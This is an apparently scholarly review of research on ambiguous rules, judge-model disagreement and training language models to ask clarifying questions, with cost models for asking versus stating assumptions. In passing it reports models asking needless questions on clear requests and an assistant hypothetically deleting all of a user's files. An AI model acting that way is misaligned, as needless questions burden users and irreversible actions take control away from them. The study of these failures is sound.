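Language models now often judge responses against written principles, so the wording of a rule can affect a lot of training data. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's published constitution for Claude and had five open models judge whether real chatbot conversations complied with them. For 20 of the rules, at least one judge disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two rules,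 this happened in more than 85% of conversations. One of those two required a response to show a desire solely for humanity's benefit.

To repair such rules, He and colleagues borrowed from law, where legislatures and agencies rewrite vague statutes and courts follow conventions for interpreting them. In one experiment, the researchers told all five judges to use the same convention, such as reading a rule narrowly. This usually reduced disagreement, but the best convention differed from rule to rule.

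In another, a model rewrote five vague rules. A single judge model applied each version under twelve different conventions, and the researchers measured disagreement between the verdicts by their entropy,

D = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y)

where P(y) is the share of verdicts that are y. With two possible verdicts, D is 0 if all twelve agree and 1 if they split evenly. One version of the method also penalised large changes to the text. On 5,000 new conversations, the average for a rule about minimising threats to humanity fell from 0.413 to 0.033, and the other four rules improved considerably too.

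The new wording can require something different. One original rule required the model to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty, while the revision required it not to "promote or condone" them. Disagreement fell from 0.265 to 0.027, and most of the seven people who reviewed the change saw no substantial shift in meaning. But a soup recipe satisfies the second rule and arguably not the first. Since few conversations concern torture, much of the improvement may come from making the rule trivial to satisfy. He and colleagues acknowledge that consistent verdicts need not match what the rule's writer intended. The experiment also doesn't show that separate judge models would agree on the new rules, because a single model played all twelve interpreters.

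Long, detailed specifications have the same problem. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated over 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values, such as obeying an instruction and giving sound business advice. They gave three judge models OpenAI's full specification for its models' behaviour and asked whether 5,000 responses from OpenAI's models complied with it. Claude Sonnet 4 judged 48.1% of the responses non-compliant, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Any two judges agreed on between 67.5% and 76.8% of the responses, and Fleiss' kappa across all three was 0.42.

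In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science course without evolution or climate change, and the model wrote one. o3 passed the response because it contained no falsehoods. Claude Sonnet 4 failed it because leaving out well-established theories conflicted with the specification's requirement of factual accuracy. Zhang and colleagues checked the disagreements and attributed most of them to different interpretations rather than to a judge missing something. These requests were meant to be difficult, so judges would probably agree more often on ordinary ones. The disputed cases still help whoever maintains the rules see which passages need an example or a definition.

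Kraus and Kroll advise against exhaustive definitions of vague concepts, since rigid rules can stop annotators from using the everyday understanding that developers hoped to capture. The rule about first showings, for example, would suit a catalogue of premieres better than general search questions. They recommend running a small pilot study, then checking whether each disagreement comes from the instructions or from the annotators' own judgement.

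### Letting the learner question its teacher

The overseer doesn't have to anticipate every gap if the learner can find some of them. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) tried this with robots in *Asking Smarter Questions*. A person showing a robot arm how to carry a cup of coffee may concentrate on keeping it away from a laptop and forget to keep it away from people. The demonstrations then underspecify the robot's reward for keeping its distance from people.

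The reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the distance to the laptop and how upright the cup is. An earlier method by the same group uses the variation in the demonstrations to detect which features the teacher handled carefully and which the teacher neglected. The robot keeps what it learned about the carefully handled features and starts afresh on the neglected ones. A language model picks out irrelevant features, such as the distance to an apple, and the robot assumes that these hardly matter. The robot then shows the teacher two possible movements and asks which is better. It chooses the pair for which the answer should reduce its uncertainty the most, so the movements tend to differ in a neglected feature.

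The robot can also explain what it is unsure about and ask the teacher to focus on that. The learning method then assumes that the teacher prefers movement A to B with probability

P(A > B) = 1 / (1 + e^−Σ β_l w_l (φ_l(A) − φ_l(B)))

where φ_l is the value of feature l, w_l its weight and β_l the attention the teacher pays to it. Without an explanation, β is the same for every feature. With one, it is zero for all but the neglected features, so the robot doesn't treat the answer as a verdict on the laptop.

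In simulations, starting afresh on the neglected features gave 13.0% more reward than standard preference learning after five questions, and 11.3% more after ten. In a study, 12 participants answered ten questions per task. The better starting point and the explanations each improved what the robot learned, and together they helped more than the sum of their separate effects. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and reduced participants' workload. Answering questions was much less physically demanding than guiding the arm was for participants in an earlier study, but the difference in overall workload was not statistically significant.

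The robot's diagnosis can be wrong, and the robot then discards something the teacher had taught it well. The human study avoided this risk by giving the robot the correct list of neglected features. In simulations with one neglected feature, results with explanations improved at first and then declined, because the questions were narrow and the answers contained nothing about how to balance that feature against the others. One participant was similarly unsure how much priority to give the named feature.

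No one has shown that the same procedure works for language models, but the idea applies to them too. After fifty corrected film dates, a model could ask the annotator about the first Harry Potter book, and the answer would separate competing rules much as the test items in AmbiMath do. It could also ask directly whether the annotator meant 4 November as the premiere date. The overseer would answer these questions during training, so users wouldn't have to.

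### Ambiguous notes and unnoticed readings

A written reading can itself be ambiguous, but it only has to decide between the answers in dispute. "General release" doesn't specify a country, and films often open on different dates in different countries, but the phrase is enough to rule out 4 November. Developers can check whether a note is clear enough by giving the question, the note and both dates to a second person who hasn't seen the overseer's choice. In the check by Pitis and colleagues, people chose the intended response at least 95% of the time. Those contexts were written to make the choice easy, so hurried notes from real overseers would probably do worse. The disputes over specifications are less discouraging than they look, because a note about one question covers far fewer cases than a general rule.

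A more serious problem is that overseers often don't know they have chosen a reading. Someone who has only heard of the premiere will see nothing to explain, and may just repeat the question if asked to state their interpretation. Even AmbigQA's crowdworkers missed some readings. Keeping several people's labels helps because nobody has to notice their own assumption, but it fails if they all share the same one.

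Overseers could also pick from a list of readings written by a model. In the study by Malaviya and colleagues, human annotators judged about 76% of the model-written follow-up questions important, so models can supply reasonable candidates. The model's rejected answer is also a clue to the intended reading, so before storing the correction, the system could ask the overseer whether 16 November would be right for some other event.

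However, a list can record an intention the overseer never had. Someone who never thought about the difference may tick "premiere" just to move on. The form therefore needs an option for overseers who would accept either date. If an overseer chooses it, developers should store both dates and discard the correction.

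## Training models to ask clarifying questions

An annotator can explain a correction in a note, but a user who asks when a film came out doesn't provide one. The model can still ask which event the user means, but it first has to determine whether a question is needed and which one would help.

### Choosing a question that splits the readings

The possible replies to a good clarifying question divide up the remaining readings. The usual measure of this is expected information gain, the average drop in uncertainty about the reading z once the user replies:

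EIG(q) = H(z) − Σ_a p(a | q) H(z | q, a)

Here q is the question, a is a possible reply, and H is the entropy in bits. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024) traces the idea to Lindley's 1956 work on choosing the most informative experiment.

In the earlier "Who played Annie?" example, suppose 60% of askers mean the 1982 film, 30% the 2014 film and 10% the 1999 one. Before the model asks a clarifying question, the entropy over which film the asker means is 1.30 bits.

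| Clarifying question | Replies | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Which year's film do you mean? | 60% / 30% / 10% | 1.30 bits |
| Do you mean the 1982 film? | 60% yes, 40% no | 0.97 bits |
| Do you mean the 2014 film? | 30% yes, 70% no | 0.88 bits |
| Do you mean the 1999 film? | 10% yes, 90% no | 0.47 bits |
| Could you give me more context? | "I want to know who played Annie" | 0 bits |

The yes-or-no question with the most even split gains the most. The request for context gains nothing if the user repeats the question.

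A clarifying question can gain information without being useful. Suppose people asking when the Harry Potter film went on general release are evenly split between those who mean British cinemas and those who mean American ones. Asking which they mean gains a full bit of information, but the date is the same either way. Rao and Daumé (2018), in *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, avoided this problem by using the expected value of perfect information, which measures how useful the reply is likely to be. They trained a neural network on about 77,000 posts from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where people often ask for missing details, to rank clarifying questions. On 500 test posts, its rankings matched expert judgements significantly better than the baselines did.

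A language model doesn't start with a list of readings. Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, have the model write possible solutions first and use them to choose the question:

1. The model writes a varied sample of solutions that fit the request.
2. It writes several candidate questions.
3. It works out the reply to each question if each solution were the one the user wanted. For computer programs, running the code does this.
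4. The method computes each question's information gain from how the replies divide the sample.
5. The model asks the best question.
6. It adds the user's reply to the request and starts again.

One way to choose a clarifying question is to sample possible solutions and treat them all as equally likely. The best question with a given number of possible replies then provably divides the solutions into equal groups. In an animal guessing game, GPT-3.5 Turbo found the animal sooner when this method chose among five candidate questions than when the model chose, and clearly sooner than when the sample was weighted by the model's probabilities. The advantage was much smaller for the more capable GPT-4o mini. The method also led to more correct programs when the questions were test cases for the user to confirm.

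Kobalczyk and colleagues do not resolve how to tell whether a request is ambiguous or when to stop asking questions. Their method also can't distinguish readings that are missing from the sample. If every sampled answer to the film question is 16 November, every clarifying question has an estimated gain of zero.

The same idea works for learning people's preferences. The robot planner in *APRICOT* (2024) generates yes-or-no questions about the differences between possible preferences and asks the one with the highest expected gain. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) prompted GPT-4 to ask informative questions without calculating expected gain. They gave each of 388 participants up to five minutes to state their preferences about news articles, valid email addresses or the ethics of stealing bread. In all three areas, GPT-4's yes-or-no questions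 led to better predictions of participants' later choices than a paragraph the participants wrote themselves, although the difference for stealing bread was not statistically significant. GPT-4 was instructed to ask questions in that study, and it is harder to train a model to decide for itself whether to ask.

### Judging a question by the answer it leads to

One remedy for ratings that stop at a single reply comes from Zhang and colleagues. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, they let the conversation continue before assigning a preference:

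1. They take a question with the answers that different annotators gave, and create one simulated user for each answer.
2. One model writes six candidate clarifying questions, and another writes a direct answer.
3. A third model plays each user. It sees the answer that user wants, and replies to each clarifying question accordingly.
4. An answering model reads each exchange and gives a final answer.
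5. Each clarifying question scores the share of users who got the answer they wanted. The direct answer scores the share who wanted that answer.
6. The higher score wins, and ties go to the direct answer. Direct preference optimization then trains the model on the resulting pairs.

For the film question, suppose there are two simulated users, one who wants the premiere date and one who wants the general release date. A direct answer of 16 November scores 1/2. Asking "The premiere or the general release?" scores 1 if the answering model knows both dates. If it doesn't know the premiere date, asking scores only 1/2, and the tie goes to the direct answer. This seems right, because the user would have to send another message and would gain nothing. Asking about British or American cinemas can't beat the direct answer either.

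Zhang and colleagues trained three base models and tested them on 1,960 AmbigQA questions. The table gives F1 scores for how well the set of final answers matched the reference answers.

| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, fine-tuning only | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, reward model trained on single replies | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
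| Always asks, two-turn preferences | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, two-turn preferences | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Two-turn preferences beat the single-reply reward model by 4.4 to 5.6 points, which the paper summarises as 4–5%. The gain was larger on questions with only one reference answer than on ambiguous ones: 7.3 points versus 2.5 for Llama 2, 6.8 versus 2.9 for Gemma, and 6.7 versus 5.0 for Llama 3. Identifying how the user meant the question shouldn't matter much when there is only one answer, so something else must be contributing to the gain.

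Zhang and colleagues conclude that clarifying questions can help a model recover correct answers even when a question is clear. Another possible explanation is that the simulated users know the answers. A real user who asks when something "came out" knows what they meant by the phrase but doesn't know the date. The simulated user starts from the date and writes a reply that fits it. The researchers discarded test replies that contained the answer, but the remaining replies could still hint at it.

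The model that chose whether to ask a clarifying question asked one 56% to 61% of the time and lost most of the gain. With Llama 2, it scored 24.3, compared with 23.4 for asking equally often but at random. The paper reports a 3-point gain over existing methods in judging when to ask. On this measure, answering directly is the right choice only if the question has a single answer and the model would get it right. Llama 2 made the right choice 61.9% of the time, compared with 60.1% for a prompting method, 57.7% for a separately trained classifier and 55.4% for chance. There is fairly good evidence that two-turn preferences teach a model to ask better questions, but only weak evidence that they teach it when to ask.

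### Giving each question its own credit

When a conversation contains several clarifying questions, a reward for the final answer gives the same credit to useful questions and wasted ones. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) addresses this with CIGAsk, a reinforcement learning method that adds two rewards to the usual one for a correct final answer.

One of them scores each question by comparing what happened with what would have happened if the user had not replied. A frozen copy of the model estimates the probability of the reference answer y* with the user's reply u in the conversation, and again with the reply blanked out:

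IG = ln P(y* | conversation with u) − ln P(y* | conversation without u)

Suppose the frozen model gives 4 November a probability of 30% without the user's reply and 80% with the reply "the premiere". The gain is ln(0.8/0.3), or 0.98, and CIGAsk multiplies it by 0.3 to get a reward of 0.29. If the user only repeats the question, the probability hardly changes and the reward is close to zero. This reward is available only during training because it uses the actual reply and the stored answer, whereas expected information gain averages over replies the user might give.

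The other reward depends on whether the dataset labels the question ambiguous.

| | Model asks | Model answers directly |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Labelled clear | −0.3 | 0 |

The main test used PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables. In one example, the user wants a company's operating loss carryforward, and the table has figures for both 2018 and 2019. An untrained model asked for more context, was given the same question again, and answered wrongly. The trained model asked which period the user meant and answered correctly. Li and colleagues also removed each reward to see what it contributed, using a 7-billion-parameter model.

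| Training | Answer F1 | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both rewards | 79.5% | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| No reward for individual questions | 74.4% | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| No reward based on ambiguity labels | 73.6% | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Neither | 68.3% | 8.7% | 3.5% |

The ambiguity labels evidently taught the model when to ask, and the credit for individual questions improved its answers. When the model in training scored its own questions, instead of a frozen model scoring them, F1 fell to 60.7% and the model asked about only 23.3% of the ambiguous questions.

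The model is much better at deciding when to ask than models trained on two-turn preferences, but it still asks too often. Only about 16% of PACIFIC's questions are ambiguous, so at the rates in the table, roughly three in five of the model's clarifying questions would go to users whose question was already clear.

Outside the training data, the model may ask too rarely. It asked for clarification on 9.4% of a sample from NQ Open, the collection of Google searches behind AmbigQA. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that it doesn't ask too much. But AmbigQA's annotators found more than one answer for about half of such questions, so the model probably missed most of the ambiguous ones. All the reported results come from a single random seed.

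### Learning when not to ask

Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *When to Ask, When to Answer*, built a game in which it is possible to calculate how many questions each request needs. They took dialogues from a shopping dataset in which a customer refers to an item, as in "What size is that jacket?" The model sees a list of the items the customer could mean. It can ask up to three questions, each about one attribute such as brand or position, before it names an item. A scripted user always answers truthfully. The average reward is

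(2 × accuracy − 1) − 0.1 × questions per episode

If two jackets are equally likely, guessing earns 0 on average, while asking one question that distinguishes them earns 0.9. If there is only one candidate, answering directly earns 1 and asking first earns 0.9.

The untrained model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, asked something in 51.9% of the episodes that needed no question and failed to ask in 73.9% of the ambiguous ones. It earned 0.486, less than the 0.584 earned by a model that never asks. In most of its questions it offered further help or offered to put an item in the shopping cart, and in only a handful did it ask which item the customer meant, so the 51.9% is not a rate of clarification requests. Its prompt described it only as a shopping assistant and didn't mention that it had to identify an item.

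Supervised fine-tuning on the choices of a program that knew the right item almost completely fixed the model's decisions about when to ask. The model then asked in every ambiguous episode and in no clear one, and earned 0.938. Further training with GRPO, the algorithm from the earlier analysis of noisy rewards, made it worse at episodes that needed several questions. In one of five runs, it mostly stopped asking a second question. GRPO gives every step in a conversation the same credit, which is the problem CIGAsk tries to solve.

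Khebour and Krishnaswamy's own method, BACE, leaves the fine-tuned model unchanged. The model writes both a question and an answer at each turn, and a small trained component picks between them. BACE scored 0.940, about the same as the fine-tuned model. In episodes that needed two questions, it asked exactly two and named the right item 85.3% of the time, compared with 66.0% for GRPO.

The game is much easier than the film question because the model sees all the candidates. A clear episode lists only one item, so the model can tell from the length of the list whether to ask. BACE mostly learned to ask while more than one candidate remained. With the film question, a chatbot has to work out for itself that the premiere and the general release are both possible readings, and that is most of the difficulty.

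AskBench, from Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, starts from ordinary test questions on mathematics, medicine, science and reasoning. A language model removes or blurs important details and lists what is missing. Another model plays the user, and reveals only the details that the tested model asks for. Zhao and colleagues used the same procedure to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with these rewards:

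| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Answers before the last turn | −2 |
| Asks about nothing on the list | −0.8 |
| Asks about some of the missing details | +0.8 |
| Asks about all of them at once | +1 |
| Gives a correct answer on the last turn | +1 |
| Gives a wrong answer on the last turn | −1 |
| Is still asking on the last turn | −2 |

Accuracy on the incomplete questions rose from 33.2% to 61.5%, and the share of answers the model gave after obtaining every missing detail rose from 21.4% to 67.9%. Better questions can't explain all of the improvement, because the model also became better at answering. Its accuracy on complete medical questions rose from 65.3% to 93.6%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 56.7% on the incomplete questions even though it obtained every missing detail only 12.4% of the time, so many of the listed details were either unnecessary or easy to guess.

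These rewards never favour an immediate answer, because every training question has something missing. As a result, on a separate set of tasks, the trained model asked about 94.1% of the vague ones, up from 64.7%, but answered only 62.5% of the clear ones without asking, down from 100%. Judging by the percentages, there were probably 17 vague and 8 clear tasks, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Still, such a reward seems to need a penalty for asking about clear questions, like the one in CIGAsk.

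Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents on *HiL-Bench*, where agents can ask a person for missing information. The agents solved 75% to 89% of tasks within three attempts when given all the information, but only 4% to 24% when they had to judge when to ask. Reinforcement learning that rewarded relevant questions improved this judgement in a 32-billion-parameter model.

### Simulated users and real ones

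In all of these training methods, the user's replies came from a trained model, GPT-4o, a script or the same model that acted as judge, rather than from live people. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) has the most direct comparison with people. Its benchmark, Ask2Decide, has 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers or assigning nurses. The tested model gets a short request and incomplete records, while an "operator" knows the missing facts, for example that one driver has to be back by 10:00 rather than 11:40. The model can ask questions before it submits a plan, and can revise a rejected plan twice.

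Nineteen people played the operator in 79 sessions covering 22 of the tasks. The researchers ran the same tasks with a language model told to play the operator. After a wrong plan, 43% of people's replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of the model's. People who left it out often said only that the plan was wrong. People's replies were also about a third shorter than the model's.

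With the simulated operator, 48.5% of first plans were impossible to carry out, compared with 32.9% with human operators. After revisions, the figures fell to 6.1% with the simulated operator and 7.6% with humans. A test with simulated users can therefore underestimate how well a model does at first and overestimate how well it recovers. Tang and colleagues used the human sessions to build a more realistic simulated operator, which withheld the correcting fact in 48% of replies after a wrong plan. They then tested four recent models with it on all 43 tasks.

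| Model | Questions per task | First plans impossible to carry out | Final plans impossible to carry out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 44% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 44% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 58% |

When the models had all the facts from the start, only 5% to 28% of their first plans were impossible. GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost no questions but still repaired many plans after they were rejected, so a good final result is weak evidence that a model is good at asking clarifying questions.

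Ask2Decide also tests whether models ask about facts that matter. A solver computes how much each missing fact h could cost:

Δ = min_x max{loss of plan x without h, loss of plan x with h}

Δ is the loss from the safest plan for someone who doesn't know whether h is true. It is zero if one plan is best either way, as with the question about British or American cinemas. Many important facts have a twin that sounds just as important but has a Δ of zero, such as an earlier return time for a different driver. The three models that regularly asked questions uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of the twins. On most of the larger tasks, they showed no real preference for the facts that mattered over the twins, even though GPT-6.1 Sol asked about 11 questions per task.

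The human operators were not typical users either. They had the missing facts written in front of them, and the rules allowed them to answer only questions about a specific object, so they gave no information when asked "Is there anything else I should know?" A real dispatcher would probably answer that question. *Is That Clear?* (2026), a study of how clarifying questions affect people, similarly gave participants a scenario with its requirements in bullet points. Someone who asks when a film came out has no such list, and may never have thought about the difference between a premiere and a general release.

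Simulated users are usually given the exact meaning of the request, as in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), where the user model answers from a statement of the intended reading. They can also reveal too much. The simulated user in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) was told to give one detail at a time, but an audit found two or more hidden details in 31% of its answers to one trained assistant and 20% of its answers to another. Simulated users may also answer differently from real people, since Li and colleagues found that GPT-4 could imitate people's preferences about articles and email addresses but not their moral judgements about stealing bread.

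Unrealistic replies can teach a model the wrong rule about when to ask. Take the rewards from the shopping game and suppose there are two candidates, one of them 90% likely. Guessing earns 0.8 on average. If the user gives a useful reply with probability r, and the model otherwise falls back on its guess, asking earns

r × 1 + (1 − r) × 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 + 0.2r

Asking is therefore better only if r, the chance that the user gives a useful reply, is above 50%. If the simulated user in training always gives a useful reply, asking is worth 0.9 and the model learns to ask. If real users do so only 40% of the time, asking is worth 0.78 and the model should guess instead. Nobody has measured r for ordinary users. The 43% from Ask2Decide describes reactions to a wrong plan, not replies to a question.

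More varied simulated users could help. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025) tested ten models with six kinds of simulated user, some of them uncooperative, and found that the models tended to answer too early and did worse as conversations grew longer. CIGAsk's main result held up when a smaller open model played the user, but that user was just as cooperative. An obvious next step would be to train a model with something like Ask2Decide's realistic operator, then test the model with people.

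### Who decides that a question is ambiguous

CIGAsk learns when to ask from annotators' judgements of whether a question is ambiguous. AmbigQA's workers wrongly labelled the question about the latest iPhone software ambiguous, so CIGAsk's reward would penalise a model by 0.3 for answering it without asking. If an annotator had missed the premiere and labelled the film question clear, the model would lose 0.3 for sensibly asking for clarification. It would then learn the annotator's threshold for ambiguity, just as a corrected date can teach it the annotator's reading of "came out".

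Li and colleagues acknowledge that the reward reflects these judgements, and that the model may behave unevenly towards people who phrase things differently from the annotators. They suggest replacing the labels with an estimate of how much the model's answers vary when it is asked the same question repeatedly. But such measures did only modestly better than guessing in tests by Nahum and colleagues, so they would also introduce many errors.

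Training on two-turn preferences doesn't use AmbigQA's labels directly. After this training, Llama 2's choices about when to ask agreed with the labels 53.7% of the time, barely above the 52.1% expected by chance. A separate classifier reached 59.0%. Zhang and colleagues expected some mismatch because they suspect that what is ambiguous for a language model often differs from what is ambiguous for people. Their method rewards a question when it helps the model being trained satisfy more users, which is arguably a better target than an annotator's label.

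However, the method depends on annotators to supply the list of simulated users. If they recorded only 16 November for the film, there is one simulated user, and a model that knows the date can satisfy that user by answering directly. Asking about the premiere can then at best tie with the direct answer, and the method breaks ties in favor of the direct answer. The shopping game also depends on annotators, because its candidate lists come from the dataset.

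## When to ask, state an assumption, list answers or choose silently

A model that recognises two readings of a question can ask which one the user means, answer one and state which, answer both, or pick one without comment, which is called silent resolution. The best choice depends on how likely the model's guess is to be right and how badly a wrong guess would affect the user.

### What each response costs

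In the earlier example, 60% of people who ask "Who played Annie?" mean the 1982 film. A user who gets the wrong actress puts her name in a quiz and loses five minutes sorting out the mistake. If p is the chance that the model picks the right reading and L is the time lost when it doesn't, a silent guess loses the user (1 − p)L on average, or 0.4 × 5 = 2.0 minutes.

A clarifying question takes the user time c to read and answer, which we can set at one minute. If the model states an assumption instead, it might reply that Aileen Quinn played Annie in the 1982 film. The extra words take time s to read, say 0.1 minutes. A user who meant another film sees the mismatch and asks again, which is a smaller loss, L′, of 1.5 minutes. If the model lists all three actresses, the user loses only d, the time to read the extra answers, as long as the list covers every interpretation of the question.

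| Response | Average cost | In minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Silent guess | (1 − p)L | 2.0 |
| Clarifying question | c | 1.0 |
| Stated assumption | s + (1 − p)L′ | 0.7 |
| List of all three | d | 0.2 |

The list does so well because the answers are short. If the user had asked a voice assistant for the full cast, reading out all three casts at a minute each would add two minutes, making the list no better than a silent guess.

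When a list is impractical, the choice between the other three responses depends on p, the chance that the model's best guess is right. With these figures, asking saves the user the most time if p is below 40%. Between 40% and about 97%, it is better to state an assumption. Above that, the user saves more time if the model doesn't mention its assumption.

The figures for asking and for stating an assumption are both optimistic. If only half of the users who meant another film notice the mismatch, stating an assumption takes 0.1 + 0.4 × (0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 5) = 1.4 minutes on average, which is longer than asking. It is quicker than asking only if at least 79% of them notice. If half of the users reply to a clarifying question without settling it and the model then has to guess, asking takes 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.0 minutes on average, the same as guessing straight away.

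### When the user can't undo a mistake

A stated assumption saves time because the user can correct it. If the model has already done something irreversible, L′ equals L, and stating an assumption takes 0.1 + 0.4 × 5 = 2.1 minutes. Asking a clarifying question still takes 1.0 minute, so it is faster in this case.

Irreversible mistakes also tend to be serious. The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), which describes how OpenAI's models should behave, gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". If replacing the files would take 500 minutes, a one-minute question is worth asking unless the model is more than 99.8% sure that the user wants them deleted.

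Microsoft's *Scope services when in doubt*, a design guideline for AI products, makes the same argument about phone calls. If a user asks an assistant to call Bill and has two contacts with that name, asking which one can be less trouble than calling the wrong one. The guideline also suggests that a system do less when the user's goal is unclear. In the desktop example, the assistant could move the files into a new folder, which the user can reverse in seconds. This lowers L′, so stating an assumption may be enough.

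Long tasks fall in between. If an agent makes a wrong assumption, much less time is wasted when it states the assumption at the start than when it does so after three hours of work. A feature of GPT-5.4 Thinking could help. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the model can show a plan before it starts, and users can redirect it while it works.

### What developers ask of their models

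The October 2025 version of the Model Spec says that when a request is unclear, the model should first try to fill the gaps from the context or by searching. It should then weigh how serious a wrong assumption would be against the inconvenience of a question. Unless a mistake would be too serious or the task is too unclear, it should usually "take a stab" and say what information would improve the answer. For actions that the request clearly requires, it should tell the user what it will do but needn't wait for approval. It should seek confirmation before doing anything beyond those actions.

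| Request | Response OpenAI approves | Response OpenAI rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Popular colleges in Rochester | Name those in Rochester, New York, and mention that the user may have meant another Rochester | Ask whether the user means New York or Minnesota |
| The roster of "the giants" | Ask which of three teams, or answer for San Francisco if the user is known to be a fan | Give the San Francisco roster without any such context |
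| A Valentine's card for a husband | Ask about the tone and about shared memories | Write a generic card |
| Python code to translate into JavaScript, with only code as output | Assume the code will run in Node.js and say so in a comment | Ask where the code will run |

The first two examples are hard to distinguish. The rejected reply about the Giants names the San Francisco team, so a fan of the New York Giants would notice the mismatch, just as someone in Rochester, Minnesota, would notice that the colleges are in New York. OpenAI objects that the model guessed without any context, but the model also guesses in the Rochester example. The difference may be how likely each guess is to be right. If the three teams were equally likely, stating an assumption would take an average of 0.1 + 0.67 × 1.5 = 1.1 minutes using the earlier figures, slightly more than asking. If most people who ask about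 Rochester mean the one in New York, stating the assumption clearly takes less time.

The card is different because the request is missing information that the model can't guess. A rough draft might still help some people work out what they want to say, and the same section of the Spec encourages models, where feasible, to start work while they ask.

This section is a guideline, the weakest kind of rule in the Spec, so context alone can override it. OpenAI has since updated the Spec. The release notes for the 18 August 2026 version mention clearer guidance on false premises and a new section on being clear about capabilities and limits, but no change to the advice on clarifying questions.

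A larger revision followed on 29 October. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the Model Spec now centres on five values, including faithfulness to human intent. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, the model should disclose its assumption or ask instead of deciding silently when context is unclear or sensitive, or when an action is expensive. For example, an agent that pays bills automatically should check with the user if a payee's bank details have changed.

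Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, interprets the new version as telling the model to cover several readings of an ambiguous question where possible. That would favour lists more than the Rochester example does, although Mowshowitz finds the new version similar to the old one overall. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little help with difficult cases. This seems true of the bill example, because changed bank details are a familiar sign of fraud and hardly anyone would argue for paying without verifying them.

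The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude gives more general advice. Claude should interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally, and consider the user's underlying goals and unstated standards. On long autonomous tasks, where waiting for a person can waste a lot of time, Claude should look for ways to ask questions while it keeps working, or to make its choices clear and reversible. According to the constitution, pausing is most likely to be worth the delay just before a destructive action. OpenAI's advice on this subject is much the same, although Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character with OpenAI's reliance on rules.

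Neither document shows how the models behave. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its models did not yet fully follow the Spec, and Cornelißen quotes the same admission from the October 2026 version.

### Naming the reading in every answer

Su and Cardie argue that models should tell users about the ambiguity they recognise. A user who doesn't know the film had a premiere can't object to a missing date, so only the model can point out that there is a choice. False alarms make this difficult. In their tests, GPT-4.1 flagged about three quarters of the ambiguous questions but also half of the clear ones.

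How much these errors matter depends on what the model does when it suspects ambiguity. Suppose half of all questions are ambiguous and carry the same penalties as the Annie question. Suppose also that a silent answer to a clear question carries no penalty.

| Policy | Average cost per question, in minutes |
|---|---|
| Always guess silently | 1.00 |
| Always ask | 1.00 |
| Ask whenever GPT-4.1 would call the question ambiguous | 0.88 |
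| State an assumption whenever GPT-4.1 would call the question ambiguous | 0.54 |
| State an assumption in every answer | 0.40 |

An unnecessary question takes a minute, while an unnecessary statement takes six seconds. Because the detector is so unreliable, it is better to state the assumption every time than to use the detector. This is less tedious than it sounds. A model can reply that the film went on general release on 16 November 2001, which names the reading in two or three extra words. It doesn't need information about the premiere to write this.

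The calculation assumes that users notice when the stated reading isn't the one they meant. If only half of them do, stating an assumption in every answer takes 0.75 minutes. That is still less time than asking whenever GPT-4.1 flags a question as ambiguous, even if every user gives a useful reply.

Naming the reading would also make corrections easier to interpret. If the model writes "general release on 16 November" and the overseer changes it to "premiere on 4 November", the edit shows that the overseer had another reading in mind. If the overseer changes only the date, they are disputing a fact about the general release. A reward that checks only the date would discard this information and score the answer zero whether or not the model stated its assumption.

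### Answers that cover several readings

In 2022, *ASQA* asked models to cover the different interpretations of a question in a single passage. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* objects that such passages are wordy and that software has trouble separating the answers. Some interpretations also contradict each other or require different code, so one passage can't combine them.

That work instead trains a model to write up to five interpretations of a question, each with its answer. In one example, a passage mentions Hilary Duff's husband and son, and the user asks "What is his name?" The model gives both answers, Mike Comrie if the user means the husband and Luca if the user means the son.

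The training data need only a set of correct answers, A, for each question. The program matches each answer in the model's set, P, with at most one answer in A and adds up the similarity scores of the matched pairs. The reward is this total divided by the size of A if the question is ambiguous, or by the size of P if it is clear.

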